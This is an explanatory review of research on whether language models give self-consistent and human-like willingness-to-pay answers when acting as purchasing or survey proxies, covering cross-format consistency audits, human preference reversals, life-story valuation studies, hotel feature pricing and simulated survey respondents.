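Averaging over calls, wordings and orders can give a developer a steady answer to one kind of question. An auction or a bargaining procedure usually needs more, because it treats the answers to many questions as measurements of the same utilities. Ford and colleagues audited six models for self-consistency to see whether the models' dollar amounts can be used this way.

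### Two ways to ask about the same flights

Omar, an imaginary traveller, is choosing between two flights. Flight *x* is slow and costs $300, and flight *y* is direct and costs $360. An item question describes one flight without its price, and the model answers with Omar's willingness to pay. Suppose its answers average $340 for *x* and $450 for *y*. An offer-pair question describes both flights with their prices, and the model answers with the increase in *y*'s price that would make Omar indifferent between them, or a negative amount if *y* would have to become cheaper.

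If Omar's utility is quasi-linear, the item answers are the values *U*(*x*) and *U*(*y*) themselves. Write *p* and *q* for the prices. If adding *r* to the price of *y* makes the two offers equally good, then

*U*(*y*) − (*q* + *r*) = *U*(*x*) − *p*,

and therefore

*r* = [*U*(*y*) − *q*] − [*U*(*x*) − *p*].

The right-hand side contains only the item answers and the known prices, so together they predict the offer-pair answer. The cross-format test compares this prediction with the model's actual answer. On the figures above, flight *x* leaves Omar $40 ahead and flight *y* leaves him $90 ahead, so the predicted difference is $50 in favour of *y*. If the model's direct answer averages $20, it differs from the prediction by $30, about 9 per cent of the mean price of $330.

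Flight *y* still comes out ahead under both methods, so a program would book it despite the $30 gap between them. But if *y* cost $400, it would be $10 ahead based on the item answers and, with the same gap, $20 behind based on the direct answer. The program would then book Omar a different flight depending on which kind of question it used.

The path test needs no item questions. Take a third flight, *m*, with one stop and a price of $330. Whatever the three flights are worth to Omar, the lead of *m* over *x* plus the lead of *y* over *m* must equal the lead of *y* over *x*, because the surplus from *m* cancels out:

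[*S*(*m*) − *S*(*x*)] + [*S*(*y*) − *S*(*m*)] = *S*(*y*) − *S*(*x*),

where *S* is value minus price. If the model answers $25 for the first step and $15 for the second, the path adds up to $40, and no set of values can reconcile that with a direct answer of $20.

Ford and colleagues also found the values that best fit all the answers about a customer at once, and measured the typical remaining error as a root mean square. For Omar's two item answers and the direct answer of $20, the best values are $350 and $440. These imply a lead of $30, and each of the three answers is off by $10, or 3 per cent of the mean price. A 9 per cent conflict between two ways of asking can therefore appear as an overall error of 3 per cent.

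### Six models, 300 questions

The audit covered flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with three short customer descriptions for each. One flight customer, for example, cares most about a low fare and will accept a less convenient flight to get it. None of the descriptions contains a dollar amount. Each model received 60 item questions and 240 offer-pair questions, each asked 15 times in separate calls, for a total of 4,500 calls per model. The first three columns of figures show the misfit as a percentage of price, and the last two show the results of 48 cross-format tests per model.

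| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Cross-format tests failed | Supported reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

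A model failed a cross-format test if the gap was too large to be sampling noise, judged by a 95 per cent confidence interval. A reversal is supported when the model's answers about the items clearly favour one offer but its answer comparing the two offers clearly favours the other.

No model was self-consistent. Five models failed the test of overall fit for all nine customers, and Qwen failed it for four. Ford and colleagues tested the fit separately for each customer by simulating 2,000 data sets in which the answers matched one utility apart from the model's own sampling noise. They counted how often the simulated misfit was at least as large as the real one. A model failed for a customer if the *p*-value was 0.0056 or less, a threshold chosen to keep the risk of any false alarm per model below 5 per cent.

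Qwen's better record doesn't mean that its answers were more consistent. If every answer has the same noise variance *σ*², the expected squared misfit is

((*Q* − *k*) / *Q*) × *σ*²/*n* + average of *δ*²,

where *Q* is the number of questions, *k* the number of fitted values, *n* the number of calls per question and *δ* the persistent discrepancy on each question. Noise raises the first term and makes a given *δ* harder to detect. On flights, Gemini's misfit was only 2.1 per cent and it failed for all three customers, while Qwen's was 5.0 per cent and it failed for one. Qwen's answers were evidently noisier, and the noise may have hidden inconsistencies as large as those of the other models.

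The hotel figures also need care. The three hotel rooms differed only in star rating (0.5, 2.8 or 5.0) and were offered at $100, $550 or $1,000 a night, so some offers were absurd, such as a half-star room for $1,000. The fit also used only three values to account for 23 answers per hotel customer, compared with 19 values for 38 answers per flight customer. A fit with more values per answer can match inconsistent answers more closely. But the cross-format tests don't depend on this fit, and their results were also worst for hotels. Even after allowing for noise, between 2 and 9 of each model's 12 hotel gaps were at least a quarter of the mean price. No model had more than 2 such gaps out of 18 for either flights or apartments.

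Yet the large hotel gaps almost never changed which offer came out ahead. Across the six models, there was 1 supported reversal in 72 hotel comparisons, compared with 12 in 108 for flights and 6 in 108 for apartments. An error can reverse a choice only if it is larger than the difference in value between the offers, so even a $20 error can matter when they are $10 apart. A procedure that only picks the best offer can therefore tolerate more inconsistency than one that uses the size of each person's gain.

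The gaps in the path test were generally smaller than in the cross-format test, and no model had more than 4 supported reversals in 96 comparisons. Failure rates varied more across models, from 6.2 per cent for Qwen to 68.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

Longer paths made the disagreement worse. In a separate check, Ford and colleagues divided a single change, such as a larger floor area or a shorter flight, into more and more steps. Going from 2 steps to 16 raised GPT-5.5's average gap from 5.8 to 11.6 per cent of the price and GPT-OSS 120B's from 8.3 to 36.2 per cent. Rounding could produce this pattern. If each step is worth $1.30 to a customer and the model rounds its answer to $2, sixteen steps add up to $32 instead of about $21. The check covered only four paths, so it can't show how fast errors grow in general, but it is a reason not to estimate a large difference in value by adding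 up many small ones.

### Could both answers be right?

The test assumes quasi-linear utility, so a person with a limited budget can fail it without making a mistake. Suppose Omar values flight *y* at $450 but has only $420 to spend. The most he would pay for it is $420, so his item answers imply a lead of (420 − 360) − (340 − 300) = $20. Asked directly, he would say he'd be indifferent between the flights if the price of *y* rose by $50, to $410, which he can afford. The two results differ by $30 even though all his answers are true.

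Budgets might explain part of the misfit for hotel rooms at $1,000 a night. In the customers' descriptions, one apartment customer wants to stay within a reasonable rental budget, and one hotel customer will pay more for a better room "but not without limit". If budgets did contribute, they should mostly lower the item answers for the best options, so the direction of the gaps would help to test this explanation. Ford and colleagues report the sizes of the gaps but not their directions.

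The audit also used only one wording for each kind of question. Since rewording alone can shift a model's answers, some of the cross-format gap may come from the wordings rather than the formats. The separate calls may also contribute to the gap, because a model that could see its earlier item answers might derive the offer-pair answer by subtraction. That would make its answers consistent without making them more accurate. The audit used no human data, so it can't show which question gives the better estimate of what a customer wants.

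*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) found that models voted for taxes higher than the maximum they named as worth paying, a conflict that the household's budget cannot explain. The study used a published survey about improving water quality and told models to advise a household of four with a stated income. In one format, the model voted yes or no on a policy that would cost the household a given tax each year for five years. In the other, it named the highest tax worth paying. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in every call at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. For a household earning $100,000, its median maximum ranged from $575 to $1,650, depending on the policy. GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern, with 87 per cent yes votes at $3,000 and maximums of $400 to $1,200.

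A bias towards "yes" may have caused much of this, and Alexander and Kling did not swap the order of the two options to check. They also tried the open question only on four older models. The two newest models in their study, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did well on simpler tests within the voting format. They voted yes less often as the tax rose, and they never valued cleaning up a whole region less than cleaning up the local watershed inside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the regional cleanup less in five of eight comparisons. Newer models may well answer one format more sensibly, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were also fairly new when they failed most of their cross-format tests in July 2026.

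### Why models' own choices look coherent

These failures seem to conflict with the research on models' own preferences, where a single utility fits very well. Mazeika and colleagues drew sets of three outcomes and looked for preference cycles. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent. They fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley-Terry in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean *μ* with a variance *σ*². The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is then

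P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*_*x* − *μ*_*y*) / √(*σ*_*x*² + *σ*_*y*²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used the same method, and even the worst of the 28 fits behind its average of 94.4 per cent predicted 88.9 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

A model's answers can rank options consistently while giving amounts that no single utility function fits. Suppose its offer-pair answers put A ahead of B by $10, B ahead of C by $10 and A ahead of C by $100. The ranking A, B, C has no cycle, and a utility function fitted to it would predict every choice correctly. But the first two answers imply that A leads C by $20, and even the closest-fitting values miss each of the three answers by about $27. Ford and colleagues prove that offer-pair answers fit one utility function if and only if the amounts add up to zero around every loop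 of offers. Here, the amounts around the loop from A to B to C and back to A miss zero by $80. A zero sum around every loop is cardinal coherence, which is much harder to achieve than ordinal coherence, which only requires that the ranking have no cycles.

The choice studies also use the same kind of question, which of two outcomes the model prefers, both to fit the utility and to test it on held-out choices. A tendency that affects every question of this kind would become part of the fitted utility instead of showing up as an error. The cross-format test can detect such a tendency because it uses a different kind of question.

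Mazeika and colleagues went beyond rankings by having models choose between outcomes and lotteries. They compared each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes, and the two were closer in larger models. This is evidence of cardinal coherence, but only within one format. The fitted utilities matched the models' answers less well when the format changed. For example, when the largest models were asked in free text which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance, given the many options, but well below the accuracy on held-out choices.

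The tasks also differ in whose preferences the model expresses. A model choosing between world events for itself doesn't have to interpret a customer's wishes, but a model pricing a hotel room for somebody who wants "good value" must decide how many dollars each extra star is worth to that person. Because "good value" is vague, the model can use one figure when it evaluates a single room and another when it compares two.

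### From choices to behaviour

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether the fitted utilities predict anything outside the choice format. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. The two texts in each pair differed in the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking for one and the bottom third for the other. Three other models then judged which text was better without being shown the outcomes.

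The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, with a confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so the preferences made no detectable difference. The models could write better texts, because when the prompt urged them to make a maximum effort, the text won 76.8 per cent of the time, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. They also responded to harmful outcomes. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, the text won only 40.5 per cent of the time against one written with no outcome attached.

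The lack of motivation is not in itself a problem for a proxy, since Ana's proxy doesn't have to want the quiet room. But it shows that a utility can predict 94 per cent of a model's answers to one question and nothing about how hard the model works for the outcomes it ranks. A good fit in one setting implies little about another, and this caution also applies when a proxy's utilities come from pairwise choices but are used in a procedure that needs dollar values.

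### People also contradict themselves

One could reply that the audit holds models to a standard that people don't meet. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed that people often choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. In a typical pair, one bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and the other offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both bets are worth almost the same on average.

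In the experiment closest to willingness to pay, 66 students first chose between bets in 49 pairs and then gave the highest price they would pay to play each one. In 39.8 per cent of cases they chose one bet but bid more for the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness alone could explain such reversals. They assumed that a share *p* of true preferences favoured the safer bet in both tasks and that people sometimes answered the opposite of what they preferred. This model could not fit the data, because *p*(1 − *p*) had to be at least 0.27 in each of the three experiments and it can never exceed 0.25. The reversals also went mostly in one direction. In a version with real money and 14 carefully instructed students, 56 per cent of those who chose the safer bet priced the riskier one higher, while only 11 per cent of those who chose the riskier bet priced the safer one higher.

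They attribute this to people pricing a bet by starting from the amount to win and not adjusting it enough for the odds. A choice has no such starting point. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) likewise concluded that reversals come mainly from the switch between choosing and pricing, especially from people overpricing bets with a small chance of a large prize, and that intransitive preferences don't adequately explain them. In the research that Ford and colleagues review, people sometimes give intransitive answers, but mostly between options of nearly equal value, and gross violations are rare once the analysis allows for noise. People, like large models, therefore rank options more coherently than they price them.

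The audit only loosely parallels Lichtenstein and Slovic's work, which compared choices with prices. Both of the audit's questions ask for an amount of money, but the model sees one item alone in the first and two offers together in the second. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) is a closer parallel. Ten models reported how they would feel about gaining or losing money and also chose between monetary options. The models weighted losses differently from equal gains when they rated outcomes one at a time, but this asymmetry largely disappeared in their choices. People also judge things differently alone and side by side, because some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. The size of a 720-square-foot apartment may be one of them.

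The reversal rates don't show whether people or models are less consistent. People's rate of 39.8 per cent is much higher than the models' 2.1 to 12.5 per cent, but the psychologists chose bets that would provoke reversals and counted each answer individually. The audit counted only reversals that were clear after averaging 15 calls, and it used flights and hotel rooms rather than bets.

Even the human evidence is less clear than it once seemed. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, point out that choices and valuations can differ even when preferences are stable, if one method is noisier. Suppose everybody slightly prefers the safer of two bets. The less noisy method might show 90 per cent of answers favouring it and the noisier one only 60 per cent, though nobody's preference has changed. When they re-examined 323 earlier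 experiments, they found that about 80 per cent were statistically consistent with stable preferences, even under the strictest of their assumptions about noise and differences between people.

A second collection of experiments recorded choices and valuations from the same people. O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of these data, although the rejections depend on the assumption that preferences and noise follow normal distributions. People were more risk-averse in their choices than in their valuations in roughly half of the groups, and less risk-averse in the other half. So people probably do contradict themselves between formats, but the direction varies too much for a designer to assume a standard human bias and check whether the model has it.

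The audit of language models avoids the problem with noise because it compares average amounts, which such noise doesn't shift, rather than shares of answers. These averages are easy to get from a model through repeated calls without memory, but very hard to get from a person, who remembers her earlier answers.

### Asking people and models the same questions

Ford and colleagues propose putting their item and offer-pair questions to the people who wrote the descriptions. For a fair comparison, each person would describe what she wants, answer both kinds of question about the same options, and answer some of them again once she has had time to forget her first answers. The model would answer the same questions from her description. At least a few of her choices should have real consequences, to show which kind of question better predicts what she takes.

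The average size of the gaps would not be enough, because a person and a model could be equally inconsistent about different things. Suppose Omar gives $340 and $450 for the two flights and then $20 for the price change. If his proxy gives the same three answers, it has represented him faithfully, and the assumption that he has one quasi-linear utility is wrong. If Omar answers $50 for the price change and his proxy answers $20, the proxy has introduced an inconsistency of its own.

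*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) gave the same shopping choices to people and to 17 models, all now old. Moving a product to a different position changed people's choices by 4 percentage points, a better rating by 5 and a nudge by 9.9. The models were often three to ten times as sensitive, with some effects above 90 points. People and models had the same kinds of weakness, but the difference in size shows why the outcome of such a comparison should be measured rather than guessed.

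If people turned out to be just as inconsistent, a model that matched them would simulate a person well but might still be a poor adviser. Alexander and Kling argue that a person who values a benefit less than one of its parts may simply have cognitive limits, but an adviser who recommends paying less for the whole benefit than for that part has made an error.

An inconsistent proxy can also be exploited if it acts on its answers. In Omar's example, the proxy values flight *y* at $450 and flight *x* at $340, but its direct answer of $20 implies that *y* is worth only $80 more than *x*. A trader who holds both flights could sell it *y* for $450, give it *x* and $80 to get *y* back, and then buy *x* for $340. The trader would hold both flights again and have gained $30, which is the gap in the cross-format test. The trader could then repeat the trades.

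Lichtenstein and Slovic used a similar trick, known as a money pump, in interviews with eleven students who had reversed their preferences. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three more did so once they understood the money pump, and two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt. A proxy that copied all these reversals would have repeated answers that most of the students were willing to change.

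## Agreement with the preferences of populations

A model can answer consistently and still misrepresent people, so testing how accurately it represents them requires human answers to the same questions. These are easiest to collect for a whole population, because averaging over thousands of people removes most of the noise in individual answers.

### Choosing between two lives

For the life-story study, Abdel Haq and colleagues started with 28 stories, each covering a whole life in three to five paragraphs. One follows a folk musician from Knoxville who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots and never marries. The researchers randomised five details in each story: the age at death (from 60 to 90), the year of death, the household income (up to a third above or below a typical figure for the occupation), whether the text included a sentence about hardship at work, and whether it included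 one about good health.

In spring 2025, Americans on the Prolific platform read six pairs of stories and said which life in each pair they would prefer for themselves. Most of them judged six more pairs about four weeks later, including one they had already seen. The final sample has 2,907 people and 29,748 choices, and is weighted to match US adults in age, gender, race, education and income.

GPT-5.4 received the same pairs and was told that it was an adult American. It answered either immediately with a single letter or after reasoning. The researchers collected its answers before the human results were public, so its training data could not have included those results, although it may have included older research on how people value longer lives.

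| Comparison | Correlation | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 and a random person, direct answers | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 and a random person, with reasoning | 0.36 | 68% |
| One person, four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 asked twice, direct answers | 0.83 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 asked twice, with reasoning | 0.88 | 94% |

Because each life is about equally likely to be chosen, the correlation is the share of matching choices minus the share of conflicting ones. Two people's choices match 61 per cent of the time and conflict 39 per cent of the time, so their correlation is 0.22. Asking the model is a better way to guess which life a stranger would choose than asking another stranger.

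### Separating noise, taste and accuracy

This doesn't mean the model knows people's preferences better than people do. One person's answers are a poor predictor of another's, partly because people sometimes answer carelessly and partly because their tastes differ. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate the size of each effect, and then how often the model identifies what the majority wants.

Their calculation starts from people's repeated answers. It assumes that everybody has a fixed true preference for each pair, states it with probability 1 − *ν*, and otherwise picks at random. Two answers from the same person are then correlated only to the extent that both are genuine, so

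(1 − *ν*)² = 0.489,

which makes *ν* 0.30. In other words, people behave as if they tossed a coin 30 per cent of the time. Half of those tosses land on the life they prefer anyway.

If everyone had the same tastes, two people would agree with each other as often as one person agrees with herself, and their correlation would be 0.489 instead of 0.217. Dividing 0.217 by 0.489 removes the noise and gives a correlation of 0.44 between two people's true preferences. If a share *q* of people truly prefer the first life in a pair of stories, this correlation is the average of (2*q* − 1)² over all pairs. The researchers assume that *q* varies between pairs according to a symmetric Beta distribution, which implies that an average of 20 per cent of people prefer the less popular life. Without that assumption, a correlation of 0.44 would fit any average from 17 to 28 per cent.

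The last step asks how well a model would do if it always knew the majority's preference. With a minority of 20.4 per cent, agreement minus disagreement would be 0.796 − 0.204 = 0.592 if nobody's answers contained noise. Human noise multiplies this by √0.489, and the noise in GPT-5.4's direct answers by √0.832, so the highest possible correlation is

0.592 × 0.699 × 0.912 ≈ 0.38.

The measured correlation of 0.326 is 86 per cent of this ceiling. With reasoning, the model reached 92 per cent of a slightly higher ceiling. These percentages estimate the share of pairs in which the model identifies the majority's preference other than by chance. The calculation assumes that it chooses at random in the remaining pairs and is right in half of them, so its underlying choice would match the majority's in 93 per cent of pairs without reasoning and 96 per cent with it.

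Both estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the 86 per cent could be as low as 63, and both are consistent with 100. Most of the uncertainty comes from the correlation between two people, because its standard error is six times that of the correlation between the model and people. The calculation also assumes that noise is equally common in every pair, though people probably waver more when two lives appeal to them almost equally. If some people remembered their first answers after four weeks, the calculation also underestimates the noise.

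A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by following the majority, even if its answers are no less noisy than theirs. Suppose 80 per cent of people truly prefer one life to another. Two people picked at random have a 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent chance of sharing a preference, whereas a model that always picks the more popular life agrees with 80 per cent of people.

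### From choices to income

Knowing which life most people prefer gives only a ranking. To estimate how much each attribute is worth, Abdel Haq and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a choice from the differences between the two stories in income, longevity, hardship at work, good health and year of birth. Income and longevity enter as logarithms, so the regression compares them in percentage terms. An attribute's valuation is its coefficient divided by the coefficient on income. If a life that was 1 per cent longer swayed choices three times as much as an income that was 1 per cent higher, the extra longevity would be worth about 3 per cent of income. Random answers shrink every coefficient by the same proportion, which cancels out in the ratio, so the 30 per cent noise in people's answers doesn't bias the comparison with a model that answers more consistently.

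The human valuations were precise enough for a useful comparison on only two attributes.

| | Direct answers | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on income (people = 1) | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Weight on longevity (people = 1) | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Weight on hardship at work (people = 1) | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Longevity in income terms, compared with people | +44% | +126% |
| Hardship in income terms, compared with people | −32% | +75% |

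The direct answers were within 50 per cent of the human valuations, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the confidence interval for longevity runs from about −2 to +91 per cent, so the data are also compatible with a large error. Even the central estimate of the error is large enough to matter for some purposes. Someone willing to give up 10 per cent of her income for a few more years of life would appear willing to give up more than 14 per cent.

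Reasoning made the model better at predicting choices but worse at valuing attributes. It gave less weight to income and more to longevity and hardship, and both changes raised its valuations. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking features of a story, while trading income against years of life may depend more on intuition. The two abilities also diverge in other OpenAI models. GPT-4o agreed with people's choices less often than GPT-5.4 did, with a correlation of 0.28, yet its valuation of longevity was only 5 per cent below people's. A developer who needs valuations should therefore test them directly rather than rely on a model's good record of predicting choices.

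The regression also estimates a value for each of the 28 stories, covering everything the researchers did not randomise, such as family, hobbies and career. A value of 0.5 means that people like these features as much as 50 log points of extra income, or about 65 per cent more. When Abdel Haq and colleagues plotted the model's values against the human ones, the slope was 1.00 for direct answers, with an *R*² of 0.84. A slope of 1 means that a story worth 10 per cent more to people is also worth 10 per cent more to the model, on average. With reasoning, the slope was 1.28 and *R*² was 0.58. The standard errors are 0.2 to 0.3, so neither slope differs significantly from 1, and the researchers attribute the exact match to luck. Still, these are the most impressive results in the study, because the stories differ in ways that no one had quantified for the model.

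GPT-5.4 reproduced people's biases less well than their tastes. A story's position on the page affected people's choices, and it affected the model's direct answers about five times as strongly in the opposite direction. With reasoning, the effect was in the same direction as in people and 1.7 times as strong. The researchers randomised the order and controlled for it, so the valuations should be unaffected.

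### What hotel guests pay for

Reusens and colleagues took their hotel rooms from a 2015 study in which Masiero and co-authors estimated what people would pay for the features of a hotel in Hong Kong. The values implied by the models' choices can therefore be compared with human ones. The figures below are in Hong Kong dollars a night, averaged over the two orders in which each pair of rooms was shown to the models.

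| Feature | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 252 | 240 | 352 |
| Each higher floor | 22 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 787 | 1,411 | 1,701 |
| Wine and beer in the free mini bar | 226 | 161 | 258 | 421 |
| Use of a smartphone | 164 | 159 | 378 | 1,273 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 421 | 730 | 1,425 |

Gemini came closest, but its values weighted room features differently from the guests'. At the same price, a room with a harbour view and no refund scores higher than a refundable room facing the city on the human averages (771 to 122), but lower on Gemini's values (252 to 421).

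The models were instructed to act as assistants deciding for a user, not to imitate hotel guests, so Reusens and colleagues use the human figures as a reference point rather than as the right answers. *PriceBench* (2026), which infers willingness to pay from the bookings of 28 models, likewise treats the result as each model's own purchasing policy. This policy matters when a user leaves out a preference. If a traveller doesn't mention cancellation, the model has to decide how much that option is worth to her, and Gemini's default value is more than three times the human average.

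Part of the gap comes from the wording of the options. Every description of the club mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in the panoramic restaurant. Removing these details roughly halved the club's value for all three models. Adding a sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled the value of the harbour view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. A hotel could exploit this by writing longer descriptions, and a comparison with human valuations is fair only to the extent that the people and the model read the same text.

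Describing the traveller in the prompt changed the models' valuations of hotel features by much more than real travellers' valuations differ. In the human study, business guests would pay about 25 per cent more for each feature than leisure guests, for example HK$513 rather than HK$411 for the club. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's implied value for the club was HK$92,562. The most expensive and cheapest rooms were only HK$1,600 apart, so price had almost stopped affecting its choices. When the prompt described a student travelling on the smallest possible budget, Gemini picked the cheaper room every time, and the other two models did so in more than 95 per cent of pairs.

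These descriptions were more extreme than the words "business" and "leisure", and a guest who isn't paying may well ignore the price. The student is the more worrying case, because even a student on a tight budget might pay a few dollars more for a refundable booking, and a model that takes "budget-friendly" literally can't be used to estimate how much more.

### Simulated shoppers

Companies usually measure how much people value a product's features with conjoint surveys, in which people choose between products whose features and prices vary. In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) ran five of these surveys with about 300 Americans each and put almost identical questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. The model's values for a laptop's storage and memory were close, at 64 to 90 per cent of the human values. Others were far off, including a negative value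 for a MacBook over a Microsoft Surface and a value for a built-in projector that was about three times too high. The model also gave a positive value to pancake-flavoured toothpaste, although people would have needed a discount of about $7 to accept it.

A single match with people's valuations doesn't show that a model will stay accurate when the options change. In a pilot, answers from a model older than GPT-3.5 Turbo implied that shoppers would pay $3.40 for fluoride, close to the $3.27 from an earlier human survey. In the main study, which added flavours to the choices, the figure was $8.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $2.60 for people. Brand and colleagues think that the extra features in the prompt changed the model's valuation but not people's.

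Newer models avoid some of these errors. GPT-4o valued the projector at about $333, close to the human figure, compared with $1,074 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned (trained further) on people's choices between ordinary laptops, it also valued the projector close to the human figure, although none of those laptops had one. But the same training made most of its valuations of tablets worse. *Large Language Models for Market Research* also describes a significant gap between model and human answers in conjoint analysis, and proposes a statistical method for combining the two instead of using the model's answers alone.

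The realism of a model's survey ratings depends on how researchers obtain them. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated shoppers with 9,300 human responses from 57 surveys about personal-care products. Asking the model directly for a rating produced unrealistic distributions, so the researchers let it reply in a sentence and measured how similar the reply's meaning was to reference statements, one for each point on the scale. A reply like "I might try it if it were on offer" would count partly towards the middle point and partly towards the one above. This method reached 90 per cent of the reliability that people show when they take a survey twice. The researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, which have an interest in cheap surveys. The study also measured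 only interest in buying a product, which is easier to predict than the price someone would pay.

Success with American consumers may not extend to other populations. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* had eight models simulate about 70,000 people in 74 countries who had taken part in a survey of preferences such as patience and willingness to take risks. The models captured many of the differences by age, gender and cognitive ability, but they agreed only modestly with individual respondents and reproduced differences between countries poorly. Their accuracy for a country was related to its economic development and digital infrastructure.

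### Too little variety

A simulated population can have the right average but the wrong spread. If half of a city's renters would pay nothing extra for a balcony and the other half would pay $200 a month, a model that outputs $100 for every renter gets the average right. But at $150 a month, half of the real renters would take the balcony and none of the simulated ones would.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) calls it a consistent finding that simulated samples vary too little and flatten or caricature groups. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that such samples can match human averages but still give different regression estimates, which is a problem for anyone who derives valuations from regressions. In *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026), several methods concentrated their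 predictions on a few answers to questions about competition and the political system, while real people's answers were more spread out.

Simulations of a population usually give the model a short description of each person and treat its reply as a random draw from everyone who fits the description. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) questions this assumption. Two 45-year-old teachers from the same town can want quite different flats, but a model given only their age, job and town has no information to distinguish them. Raising the temperature makes its replies vary more, but in the terms of the life-story study, the added variation is noise and doesn't reflect the differences in preference found in real populations.

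Training models to be assistants may contribute to the problem. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a large study whose researchers recommend base models, which have not had this training, or models trained specially for simulation. However, *Answering the persona, not the person* notes that existing evidence doesn't establish that assistant training caused the low variety it measured.

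For some purposes, a developer can ask a model about a group instead of simulating its members. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites research in which models described the distribution of a group's answers better than they simulated it. Asking what share of renters would pay $150 for a balcony might therefore work better than questioning a thousand simulated renters.

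Language models can exaggerate differences between groups as well as understate them. Brand and colleagues estimated the value of an extra gigabyte of laptop memory to people with household incomes below $50,000 and above $150,000. The human values were similar, at $17.80 and $19.40, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's were −$4.40 and $99.60. For the lower-income group, the model also chose no laptop 95 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent among real people. Fine-tuning on human answers that included income and gender brought the overall averages closer to the human ones but shrank the differences between groups. Men in the survey valued a MacBook at $50 less than a Surface and women valued it at $249 more, while the fine-tuned model's estimates were $45 more for men and $57 more for women. Depending on the error, a proxy would either stereotype a shopper by income or treat her as average.

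### Adding facts about the respondent

When a model follows majority preferences, asking it the same question repeatedly and averaging its answers makes it slightly less accurate for people with minority tastes, because averaging removes the occasional random answer that happened to be right. To serve these people, the model has to learn something about the individual that changes its answer in the right direction.

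In the life-story data, 30 per cent of answers are random, so a proxy that always predicted each person's true preference would match 85 per cent of her stated choices. A proxy that always predicted the majority's preference would match 71 per cent. GPT-5.4 matched 66 to 68 per cent, which is close to the most a proxy could achieve by predicting the average American's preferences, and 17 to 19 points below what it could achieve by predicting each individual's.

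Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to close this gap by giving the model each respondent's demographics. In another version, they also gave it the respondent's answers to the attitude questionnaire, which asked, for example, how important a long life was to them and whether they would work extra for more pay.

| Information about the respondent | Correlation with her choices, direct answers | With reasoning |
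|---|---|---|
| None | 0.326 | 0.356 |
| Demographics | 0.330 | 0.360 |
| Demographics and attitudes | 0.356 | 0.331 |

The largest gain, 0.03, is equivalent to 1.5 more correct choices per 100, and with reasoning the attitudes made the predictions worse. The attitudes also worsened the valuations most with reasoning, reducing the slope for the 28 stories from 1.28 to 0.41.

The attitude answers changed GPT-5.4's choices more than repeating the same question would have, but didn't bring them meaningfully closer to the respondents' choices. The attitude answers were not just noise, since people's answers in the two surveys had correlations of 0.62 to 0.84. Eight general attitudes may be weak predictors of which of two detailed life stories a person will choose. A statistical model trained on the same answers and choices would help show whether the answers lacked the necessary information or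 GPT-5.4 failed to use it.

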